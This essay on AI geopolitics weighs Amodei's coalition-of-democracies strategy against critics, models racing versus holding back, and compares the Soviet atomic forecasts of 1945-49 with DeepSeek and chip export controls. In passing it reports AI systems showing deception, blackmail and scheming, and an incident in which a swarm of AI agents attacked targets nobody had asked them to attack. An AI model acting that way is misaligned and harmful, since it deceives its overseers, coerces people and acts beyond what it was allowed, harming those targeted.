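Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, accepts Amodei's account of the risks but thinks they call for a wider institution. An engineered disease would spread regardless of which countries had joined the coalition. Inspectors need access to the places where dangerous AI might be built, including places the coalition doesn't trust. Countries are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write, but developing countries appear in the June essay only as recipients of benefits.

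Ryan notes that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but leaves out the inspection system of the nuclear age, which included rivals. Ryan wants a body with authority beyond any single coalition to certify the most dangerous AI systems and, where necessary, restrict them. Ryan also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, for which countries spent a decade negotiating inspections before the talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan sees this as a reason to start early on AI, but it could equally suggest that an AI inspection agreement would come too late.

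Another criticism concerns the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which arms itself in response. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article in Current Affairs, faults Amodei for ignoring it. The problem may be worse than the article suggests, because the 2024 version of the entente openly aims at military superiority and at isolating adversaries, so China could understand it correctly and still feel threatened.

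The coalition's terms also give an autocratic government no safe way to join. Amodei writes that China already uses AI surveillance, including to repress the Uyghurs. To join, its leaders would therefore have to dismantle part of the apparatus that keeps them in power. They would also have reason to expect subversion after joining. In 2024 Amodei hoped that AI could give every dissident an adviser more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, and that dictators would be unable to block it. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, offers China noninterference. The June essay's promise that members keep authority over their own affairs is some reassurance, but it is hard to reconcile with the wish to disrupt autocracies from the inside.

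Amodei's defenders could reply that keeping such governments out is the purpose of the coalition. Amodei argues that even a stable balance of power could leave billions of people under AI-powered dictatorships with no means of resistance, and a wider institution that accepted those governments would not help. But containing China indefinitely requires a lasting lead, and he expects chip denial to work for only a few years. His strategy therefore depends on the leading side being able to use AI to build better AI and so keep pulling ahead.

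### Control and autocracy

Amodei agrees with Tegmark that developers could lose control of AI, and he reports that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming. But he denies that disaster is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone, and thinks the odds are good if people act carefully. He also thinks authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if democracies stopped, because nobody could enforce an agreement to stop.

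A simple calculation helps locate the disagreement. Suppose that permanent autocracy would be as bad as losing control of AI. Let *q* be the chance that democracies lose control if they race and win, and *r* the chance that an autocracy builds powerful AI if they hold back. An autocracy that builds it either loses control or uses the AI to make its rule permanent, and both are disasters. The risk of disaster is therefore *q* from racing and *r* from holding back, so racing is better when *q* is smaller than *r*.

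Amodei thinks *q*, the chance that racing ends in loss of control over AI, is fairly low, and *r*, the chance that China races even if democracies don't, is close to 1. Tegmark thinks *q* is close to 1 and *r* is much lower, because China's leaders don't want to lose control either. The case for racing also depends on how bad autocracy would be, but less than one might expect. If *r* is 50 percent and autocracy is as bad as losing control, democracies should race as long as *q* is below 50 percent. If autocracy is only half as bad, the threshold falls to about 33 percent.

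The two estimates are also connected, because good evidence that nobody can control powerful AI would raise *q* and probably lower *r* by giving China a reason to stop. The most important question is therefore whether engineers can learn to control powerful AI in the few years that a lead might provide. Amodei's buffer is very valuable if they can, but otherwise a longer lead mainly affects which country loses control.

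Amodei has since moved closer to Tegmark on the speed of development. In January 2026 he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but on 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asks the whole industry to slow down. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) attributes the change to AI systems having begun to help build their successors and to an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. According to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), only one of the three steps in Amodei's essay is a commitment, which is that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two are requests to others.

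In his September essay, Amodei still asks Washington not to sell chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". Yet Amodei accepts that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation. Negotiations with China and the safety work would then both have to fit into the few years he expects to gain from chip denial.

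## How long a lead lasts, judged by the Soviet test of 1949 and DeepSeek

Aschenbrenner's plan needs a two-year lead, and Amodei's entente needs one that lasts through several years of safety work and diplomacy, so both depend on a forecast of when China will catch up. The United States had to make a similar forecast about the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, and nearly all the Americans who tried got it wrong. The historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, thinks their task was still much easier than forecasting AGI, because they had one rival to watch and had already built the weapon themselves.

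### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

Bush and Conant thought in 1944 that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it would take twenty. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Bush and Conant wanted to share scientific information under international control, while Groves expected the bomb to give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials advising on atomic policy, met with industrialists and came away believing that the American lead in production plants was three to ten years, according to Atomic Archive.

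Forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb multiplied after Hiroshima. Gordin collected many of them, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traced those of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 1950–1965 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
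| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960–1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | 1947 |
| Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–1953 |
| Physicist Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The people with the most access to secrets tended to give the longest forecasts, and less informed people were more accurate. Gordin explains this partly by profession. Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them able to work out the science. Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, thought the hard part was the industry, and he didn't believe the war-damaged Soviet economy could supply it. One exception among the physicists was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos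 laboratory that designed the bomb. He wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and in 1954 he admitted that this had been a bad guess.

Many forecasters said "five years", but they kept saying it as the years went by, and they rarely specified whether they meant a first test, a stockpile, or a bomber able to reach American cities. A forecast's accuracy also depends on the starting date. Four years from September 1944, when Bush and Conant made their forecast, ended almost a year before the Soviet test, while four years from the first American test ended only six weeks before it.

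The CIA's first estimate rested on so little evidence that its drafters called such projections "at best educated guesswork". Steury observes that the estimates became more precise and less accurate over the next two years. By July 1948 the agency considered a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 only remotely possible. It told the president that the project's lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority the previous summer, according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The agency repeated its estimate of mid-1953 on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr notes that it did so again on 20 September, while American scientists were confirming the test.

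The July 1949 estimate shows how new evidence could mislead. A State Department cover note said that reliable intelligence had at last replaced educated guesses. The intelligence proved that the Soviets were producing heavy water on a large scale. With heavy-water reactors alone, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The alternative was a graphite reactor, but the analysts had not heard even "low grade rumors" of suitable Soviet graphite. Soviet physicists had already started a graphite reactor on 25 December 1946, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014). Still, the analysts did not rule graphite out, and they kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because they had spotted what looked like a plutonium extraction plant.

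### Uranium

The largest analytical mistake was about uranium. The United States and Britain had set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's supply. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) reported that they and their partners controlled 97 percent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. Later accounts sometimes misstate this as 97 percent of the world's uranium. Groves estimated in the same memorandum that the partners held only 35 percent of the large low-grade deposits, with the rest in Russia and Argentina.

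CIA analysts knew that the Soviet Union lacked high-grade ore and that the West was restricting exports of ore-processing equipment, so they concluded that the Soviet atomic project must be very short of materials. According to Steury, a March 1948 report relied heavily on the assumption that the export restrictions were working.

There was good evidence against this view. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, roughly a hundred times total American production. That was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

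In June 1947, the CIA calculated from the calcium reports that the Soviets seemed to be building two plutonium reactors. It then decided that they could not have enough ore for them and had probably made only enough metal for a very small pilot reactor. The analysts had trusted pre-war geological surveys over reports from inside the factory. Shipping papers then showed three rail cars of the calcium leaving for a Soviet uranium plant in late July, but in December the CIA still doubted that the Soviets could produce a bomb before 1953.

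By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals and had found more in Germany. According to the Historical Association, nobody knew in August 1945 that Saxony had the richest uranium deposits in Europe. Miners there produced 17 tons in 1946. By July 1949 American analysts estimated Saxon output at 250 to 400 tons of uranium oxide a year, but they expected the deposits to run out in about a year. The Soviet mining company in Saxony had around 200,000 employees in 1950–51, according to its successor, Wismut.

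The uranium shortage did slow the Soviet project, and Gordin counts it among the main causes of delay. But the analysts overestimated how long Western control of uranium would hold the Soviets back.

### Stalin's priority

Groves wrote in a memorandum of December 1945 that the Soviet Union probably could not use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Seven weeks later Stalin met Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet nuclear project's scientific director, and told him there was no need to look for the cheapest way. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946) records that Stalin wanted the work done "on a Russian scale" and promised the utmost help.

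Groves had based his forecast on what the Soviet economy could do in normal circumstances. But Stalin could take food and labour from an impoverished population without facing unrest, and strip factories from the countries his army occupied. Gordin thinks this is why the physicists' forecasts were more accurate. They had looked mainly at the science, which terror couldn't speed up, and Stalin removed much of the industrial delay that Groves had added to his estimate.

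But even Stalin's government expected to finish sooner than it did. A secret order of June 1946 told the designers to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948, according to Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*. The test came twenty months after that deadline. The project's managers had the information the CIA lacked, yet their error was almost half the size of the CIA's, which had predicted too late a date.

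### Fuchs and the other spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. In 1946 the leaders of the Soviet project decided to copy the American designs as closely as possible. Goncharov and colleagues explain that the stolen material let Soviet scientists design the bomb while they were still setting up their laboratories. The scientists still repeated the experiments and theoretical work before testing anything. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* recounts that when former Soviet intelligence officers claimed the credit in the 1990s, the scientists replied that the material had kept them off false trails but had left them many questions to solve.

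In 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Nuclear Museum estimates that all Soviet spying together saved six months to two years. By these estimates, the Soviet test would have come between early 1950 and the summer of 1951 without spying. The CIA's most probable date was 46 months late, so espionage accounts for at most about half of the error, and perhaps as little as an eighth. The CIA made no allowance for espionage, and as late as 1950 it believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

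### Knowing that it could be done

The Americans had spent a fortune on the atomic bomb without knowing whether it would work, but after Hiroshima Stalin could spend a fortune knowing that it would. Steury calls this an incalculable advantage and faults the CIA for using the American project's timetable to predict the Soviet one.

Knowing that a bomb was possible may have mattered more for the decision to build one than for the speed of building it. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years, and Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster, though every later one knew it could be done. The Soviets had stolen designs and still took four years from the start of their all-out effort.

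### How Washington found out

The United States learned of the test because it had been preparing since September 1947, when General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, gave the air force the job of detecting foreign atomic explosions. After a weather plane picked up suspicious debris on 3 September 1949, more planes collected samples, which a private laboratory and Los Alamos analysed separately. The Americans warned Britain that the radioactive air would pass north of Scotland, and British planes found it there. Without the warning they might have missed it, because their next routine flight was not until 14 September. The US Navy also found traces in rainwater in Alaska and Washington. Analysts worked out from the debris and the winds that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August.

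In *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R*, Truman (1949) told Americans they were entitled to know about atomic developments as far as national security allowed. He did not say when the Soviet test took place or how it was detected, but according to Burr, Soviet spies at the British embassy soon learned how it was detected.

The Soviet government had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid speeding up the American programme. Its reply to Truman did not admit to a test and suggested that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov had hinted at this in November 1947. The American government could learn little from Soviet statements about how far behind the Soviets were, since they had reasons both to claim the bomb early and to hide it once they had it.

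The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that his agency had been off by only "a few months". That is roughly true if measured from mid-1950, the earliest date the CIA had thought a Soviet bomb possible. The test came ten months before even that worst-case date, and this error should most worry strategists who plan around a lead.

### What DeepSeek matched

In December 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V3, a general language model that performed about as well as leading American models on many tests. In January 2025 it released R1, which it had built by training V3 to reason at length before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. Both DeepSeek models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In June 2024 Situational Awareness had rated Chinese models as comparable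 at best to those of second-tier American labs, though it also warned against writing China off.

The cost attracted more attention than the performance. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 for about $5.58 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. The figure covers one successful training run of V3 and excludes the purchase of the chips, failed experiments and the additional training that produced R1. Analysts at Bank of America called the figure misleading because it left out research costs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek had stated that exclusion in its report, but many people compared the figure with American companies' entire budgets.

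NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store and unsettled American markets. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips if good models were so cheap to train.

### Amodei's calculation

Two days later Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Willison (2025) quotes its starting point, that researchers constantly find ways to train models more efficiently. Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly a year before V3, so a model of the same quality should have cost about a quarter as much by the end of 2024. He judged V3 weaker by about a factor of two in effective training,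 which makes its expected cost an eighth of Sonnet's, or about $5.6 million if Sonnet cost $45 million.

He therefore thought the price was on trend. He summed up DeepSeek's achievement as a model close to American ones "7-10 months older", a line that Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes. R1 impressed him less because training models to reason was so new that a small amount of it brought large gains, so several companies could temporarily do it well. He expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly as the leaders spent more.

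Dario Amodei was worried because DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering of the leading American companies. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025 that until recently only three to five companies, all American, could produce frontier models.

The essay also contains an early version of the claim that a lead can compound. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get the chips, it would have such AI too. Otherwise only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while, and they might make their lead durable by using AI to help build better AI. He said it was unclear whether the advantage would last. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and benefits from restrictions on it, but anyone can redo his arithmetic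 with different assumptions.

### What export controls can delay

DeepSeek is weak evidence about whether export controls work, because the controls had not fully applied to it. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first American controls, and selling it to China was legal until October 2023. Amodei said that other chips had been smuggled. In any case, nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips.

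His argument for the controls is that more chips produce a better model however efficient training becomes. A company that can now get a decent model for $10 million can get a much better one for $1 billion. This is a good argument that controls can keep a rival behind, but falling costs also limit how long controls can deny it any particular capability. If costs fall fourfold a year and both sides know the same methods, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power can train the leader's present model after about 20 months, and a rival with a fifth can do so after about 14.

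Epoch AI, a research group, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Yet among the large computing clusters it had catalogued by May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity and China about 15 percent. If computing power alone determined the lag, it would be closer to 14 months. The difference might come from Chinese engineering, from American capacity being split among rival companies, or from copying.

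OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later said that it had trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In a July 2026 complaint, Anthropic accused Chinese companies more generally of distillation. If the accusations are right, the measured lag partly reflects how quickly Chinese companies can imitate a released model, and is less useful for estimating how long they would take to build one without a model to imitate.

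Test scores may also overstate how close an imitator is to the leader. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's best model trailed American ones most clearly in software engineering and cybersecurity, which matter more to a strategist than school mathematics. The center has an interest in American success, but developers have also found that imitation works best on the kinds of question the imitator has seen.

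### Two kinds of surprise

The Soviet test of 1949 showed that the American lead was shorter than the U.S. government believed. Forecasters had no established trend to work from, only the successful American project and the failed German one. Few experts doubted that the Soviets could eventually build a bomb, and Stalin had made cost irrelevant, so the surprise was how soon they succeeded.

Whether DeepSeek showed the American lead to be shorter than believed depends on who was surprised. The low cost surprised investors, but if Amodei's fourfold estimate is right, they should have expected it. People who thought only American companies could do frontier engineering had a better reason for surprise. Their mistake resembled Groves's low opinion of Soviet engineers, and the lead was shorter than they had believed, whatever the trend in costs.

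The Soviet test ended the American monopoly permanently, whereas DeepSeek caught up with models that their makers were already replacing. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before R1 came out. An average lag of seven months over several years means that the lead was repeatedly renewed, as the atomic monopoly never was, but seven months is less than a third of the two years that Aschenbrenner wants.

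Observers misjudged controls on scarce inputs in both periods, but in opposite directions. In 1948 the CIA took the restrictions on uranium and equipment as evidence that the Soviets were stuck, while in 2025 many commentators took one good Chinese model as evidence that restrictions on chips had failed. Both groups assumed that controls either stop a rival or do nothing, when these controls caused a delay of unknown length.

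Self-interest also affects estimates. Gordin notes that the US Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it later, and both could find supporting data. He sees the same conditions in AI today, where companies keep the secrets and nobody is quite sure what "AGI" would mean. Chip makers gain if Washington thinks controls are useless, and AI companies gain if it thinks the race is close.

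### Whether a lead compounds

The strongest reason to think that an AI lead will last longer than the American atomic monopoly did is that AI, unlike atomic bombs, might design better versions of itself, so that whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out eight possible futures for American strategy and treats a lead that nobody can ever close as an extreme case of one of them, in which superintelligence is possible and copying is hard.

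People who make this argument often confuse the gap in capability with the lead in time. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one of them a year behind, and capability doubles every six months. The leader is then four times as capable. If AI takes over the research and capability doubles every three months, the leader will be sixteen times as capable once both countries have reached this stage. It will still be exactly one year ahead, because its rival also speeds up, a year later.

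Self-improvement therefore makes each month of lead more valuable but doesn't make the lead longer. For the lead to grow, the rival has to move more slowly along the same path, perhaps because it has fewer chips to run its AI researchers on, or the leader could use its temporary superiority to stop the rival from following. Amodei's durable advantage needs one of these as well as AI that improves AI. The export controls are meant to slow the rival, but only for a few years.

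If a rival can steal or reproduce each new model within two months, the lead never exceeds two months, however fast the leader improves. If capability doubled every three months, a two-month lead would make the leader only about 1.6 times as capable as the rival. Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive, warns in Situational Awareness that a thief willing to take less care than the leader could get through the intelligence explosion faster and come out ahead. His forecast of a lasting lead therefore depends on security that he said American labs lacked.

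This danger is probably greater with AI than it was with the atomic bomb. Fuchs gave the Soviets a design, but they still needed reactors, ore and several years. A stolen AI model is closer to a stolen bomb, because the thief needs chips to run it but doesn't have to repeat the training. Distillation is less dangerous to a leader, because an imitator can copy only models it can use. A company could protect its lead by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next ones.

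Even perfect security would not hide that a technology works once it is released or used. OpenAI did not publish its method for training o1, but every other laboratory learned from the model's release that training a model to reason at length was worth the money. Stalin had learned the same about the bomb from Hiroshima. A government could avoid this by keeping its superintelligence secret, but then it could not use it to persuade anyone to accept a deal.

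The next stage of the nuclear race gives some indication of what happens to a lead without self-improvement. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own nine months later, in August 1953. But the Soviet design was less powerful and of a different type, and the Soviets did not test a true equivalent until November 1955, which makes the lead three years. Either lead is shorter than the four years the United States had with the atomic bomb.

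## What the atomic monopoly could and could not compel

The value of a lead depends on what its holder can get with it. During its four-year atomic monopoly, the United States wanted the Soviet Union to accept freer governments in Eastern Europe and reopen the roads to Berlin, among other things. It got little of what it wanted, and historians disagree about how much the bomb contributed to what it did get.

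The economist Thomas Schelling later distinguished deterrence from "compellence", which means making a rival do something it has refused to do, or give up something it already has. Compellence is usually harder because the rival has to give in publicly, whereas a rival that is deterred can claim it never meant to attack. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both propose strategies that require compellence, because they want China to abandon a project it is already pursuing.

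### The stockpile

The American stockpile was tiny, and its official 1949 total stayed secret until 1993. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

| Year | Bombs | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
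| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Some accounts give different figures. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives 56 bombs for 1948, which seems to be the official count before subtracting the six that the government retired that year. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949.

Truman did not learn how few bombs there were until 1947. According to *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002), someone present recalled that he "looked grim and gray". The military thought it would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and it lacked the teams to assemble even the few in the stockpile.

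In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on Soviet policy under the monopoly. All the crews combined could prepare two a day. Until the middle of that year only 30 to 35 B-29 bombers could carry the weapon, and they had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. Battle, writing about the early Strategic Air Command, counts 22 such planes in 1947. The command had no access to the bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept.

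General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948 and ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit the target. Half of the 303 bombing runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

### What the war planners expected

The American war plan in early 1949, code-named Trojan, called for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, prepared by Harmon, Rice and colleagues for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that the attacks would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but would not bring about surrender. It predicted that most of the population would become more willing to fight, and that the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe and the Middle East, although the army would later run short of fuel.

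Even this estimate was optimistic. The officers did not account for planes failing to reach their targets. They also assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point, although LeMay's crews had missed by more than three times that distance.

Harmon and colleagues still recommended preparing to use the bombs early, because no other weapon could do serious damage to the Soviet Union quickly. But the planners expected a long war. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes the plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, in which Western forces would lose the European continent, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back as they had in 1944. Holloway thinks Soviet planners probably imagined much the same war.

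### Byrnes at the London conference

James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to London in September 1945 to negotiate peace treaties with Germany's wartime allies. On 11 September, the day the conference opened, Secretary of War Stimson warned Truman that negotiating with the atomic bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust and speed up the Soviet bomb project (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*).

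Byrnes refused to discuss treaties for Romania and Bulgaria until they had more democratic governments. He made no nuclear threat, but Holloway notes that the Americans had hoped to find Stalin readier to compromise. Stalin's cables to Molotov, his foreign minister, show the opposite. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) quotes Stalin telling Molotov on 12 September to concede nothing on Romania. Two weeks later Stalin told him to stand firm even if the Americans offered concessions, since a failed conference would be a failure for Byrnes. Molotov agreed but still hoped for a trade. In his reply, *Molotov telegram to Stalin* (1945), he proposed to negotiate if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or the control of occupied Japan.

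The London conference of foreign ministers broke up in early October 1945 without a joint statement, and the bomb was only one reason. The immediate dispute was over whether France and China could take part in the treaty discussions. Molotov had agreed to this on the first day, and Stalin furiously made him take it back. Pechatnov thinks the anger was genuine, but also that Stalin saw toughness as the best way to devalue the American bomb.

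The Soviet Union also left London with nothing, having asked for a share of control over Japan and a trusteeship in Tripolitania, in what is now Libya. Each side could refuse the other's demands, but neither could make the other give up anything it held.

Back in Washington, Byrnes still wanted a "decent peace" before any international talks on the future of the bomb, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945). Stalin expected the Allies to make the first move towards a compromise, and they did. In Moscow in December, Byrnes settled for a promise that the Romanian and Bulgarian governments would each take in two opposition ministers, which left the Communists in control of both governments.

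### The dispute over atomic diplomacy

In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), the historian Gar Alperovitz argued that the United States had bombed an almost defeated Japan largely to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in Europe. Byrnes gave the theory some support that same year when he said on television that he had wanted the Pacific war to end "before the Russians came in", as NZPA-Reuter reported in *War-time Ally Mistrusted*. Gill's *Cold War Origins* describes officials who thought the wartime agreements had given Stalin too large a role, and who first tried economic pressure by cutting off American aid.

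Among the critics, Robert James Maddox accused Alperovitz of misusing his sources. Barton Bernstein took a middle position, arguing that Truman used the bomb mainly to end the war and that influence over Stalin was a welcome extra. Holloway agrees with Bernstein.

This dispute is mostly about American motives, and even if Alperovitz is right about them, the pressure may have failed. His best example of success is Bulgaria, which postponed an election in August 1945, less than three weeks after Hiroshima, after Washington and London objected to how it was being run. The Communist-led front still won the postponed election that November.

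In Holloway's account, Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he set up the committee that turned the Soviet atomic project into a crash programme. The most lasting effect of any atomic diplomacy in 1945 was therefore probably to shorten the American lead.

### Where Stalin pushed and where he stopped

The monopoly did not stop Stalin from tightening his hold on Eastern Europe. Poland's Communists won a rigged election in January 1947. Czechoslovakia's Communists took power in February 1948, even though Soviet and American troops had both left the country at the end of 1945.

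*The Soviet Union versus the United States* makes the best case that the bomb restrained Stalin elsewhere. In August 1945 he asked for an occupation zone in Japan, and Truman refused. Eleven days later the Soviet military forbade its ships and planes to go near Hokkaido, the northern island. Stalin also dropped his demands on Turkey in 1946, gave the Greek Communists little help, and told the French and Italian parties to work within coalition governments.

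Armies and navies explain much of this pattern without the bomb, since the Americans were occupying Japan and the British were in Greece. Iran is a harder case. Soviet troops stayed there past the agreed deadline of 2 March 1946 but left by May, after Iran took the matter to the United Nations with American support. This is the closest the period comes to successful compellence. But Iran had also offered the Soviet Union an oil agreement, which is a simpler explanation for the withdrawal. Soviet troops did not return when Iran later went back on the agreement, and fear of the United States is a more plausible explanation for that than for the withdrawal.

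Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise in negotiations, because he feared that compromise would make him look easy to intimidate.

### The bombers sent during the Berlin blockade

Truman sent B-29s to Europe in July 1948, a few weeks after the Soviet Union closed the roads to Berlin. Holloway calls this deployment the most overt use of the bomb in support of American foreign policy in those years. The planes had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. *No Blank Cheque* (2007), an article on the British airbases, adds that Britain and the United States had not agreed on the terms under which the bombers would operate.

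The blockade lasted another ten months, until Stalin accepted that the airlift had defeated it. The bombers did not reopen the roads, but they may have helped keep the crisis from becoming a war. Soviet forces could have overrun West Berlin quickly, yet they made few preparations for a wider conflict. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this restraint partly to fear of nuclear war, but concedes that it has little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an atomic response when deciding what to do about Berlin.

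American officials believed the gesture had worked. In July 1950, soon after the Korean War began, Truman sent B-29s to Britain and Guam, again without nuclear weapons.

### Was the stockpile too small?

The simplest explanation for the poor results is that the United States had too few bombs and Stalin knew it. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Fuchs had given Moscow a good idea of how few there were.

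A shortage of bombs can't be the whole explanation, because the results hardly improved as the stockpile grew. By 1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful, yet China entered the Korean War against American troops that autumn. Some Chinese leaders had feared an atomic attack, but those who favoured entering the war argued that the Soviet alliance would deter one.

The AI strategies have a good answer to the problem of scarcity. Developers can run as many copies of a finished model as they have chips for, and Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build the weapons that the copies design. The leader in these forecasts would not face the kind of shortage that left the United States with only thirteen atomic bombs in 1947.

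However, in 1948 the United States was short of crews, aircraft and bombing accuracy as well as bombs. A country that leads in AI might face similar delays in turning a design into a working military force. The Modern War Institute article cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb them often matters more than inventing them. Suppose the leader is a year ahead in AI and needs eighteen months to build the sensors and interceptors that its AI has designed. If China needed as long to build its own, the leader would still have them a year earlier. But China would have eighteen months to respond, and for the last six its AI would be as good as the AI that designed the leader's forces.

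### Doubt, hostages and Stalin's nerve

Stalin also had reason to doubt that Truman would use the bomb. A threat to use it over a dispute such as the composition of the Bulgarian cabinet would have been hard to believe. A few Americans called for preventive war, but Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. In September 1948 he approved a policy that required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons, but he said privately that he prayed he would never have to decide to use them.

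An AI threat might be more believable than an atomic one, because carrying it out could be less horrible. Aschenbrenner imagines disarming China with hardly any casualties, and a president might order that more readily than the bombing of a city. But everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and an AI capability would be harder to prove. If the United States showed China that it could break into Chinese missile controls, China would repair the weakness, and if it kept the method secret, China would have only America's word that it worked. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei says much about how to solve this problem.

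During the monopoly, the Soviet Union could counter the American atomic threat by threatening to overrun Western Europe. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* puts 30 to 35 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe, with another 135 to 140 at home, against about ten Western divisions in March 1949. American planners thought the Soviets could take the whole continent in about six months. The United States could destroy Soviet cities, but it would probably lose the allies it was trying to protect.

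China could threaten more than Stalin could. Its missiles can reach American cities, and it could attack Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Superintelligence might eventually remove the missile threat, but until then the country leading in AI would be roughly where the United States was in 1948, with a growing advantage that it could not safely use.

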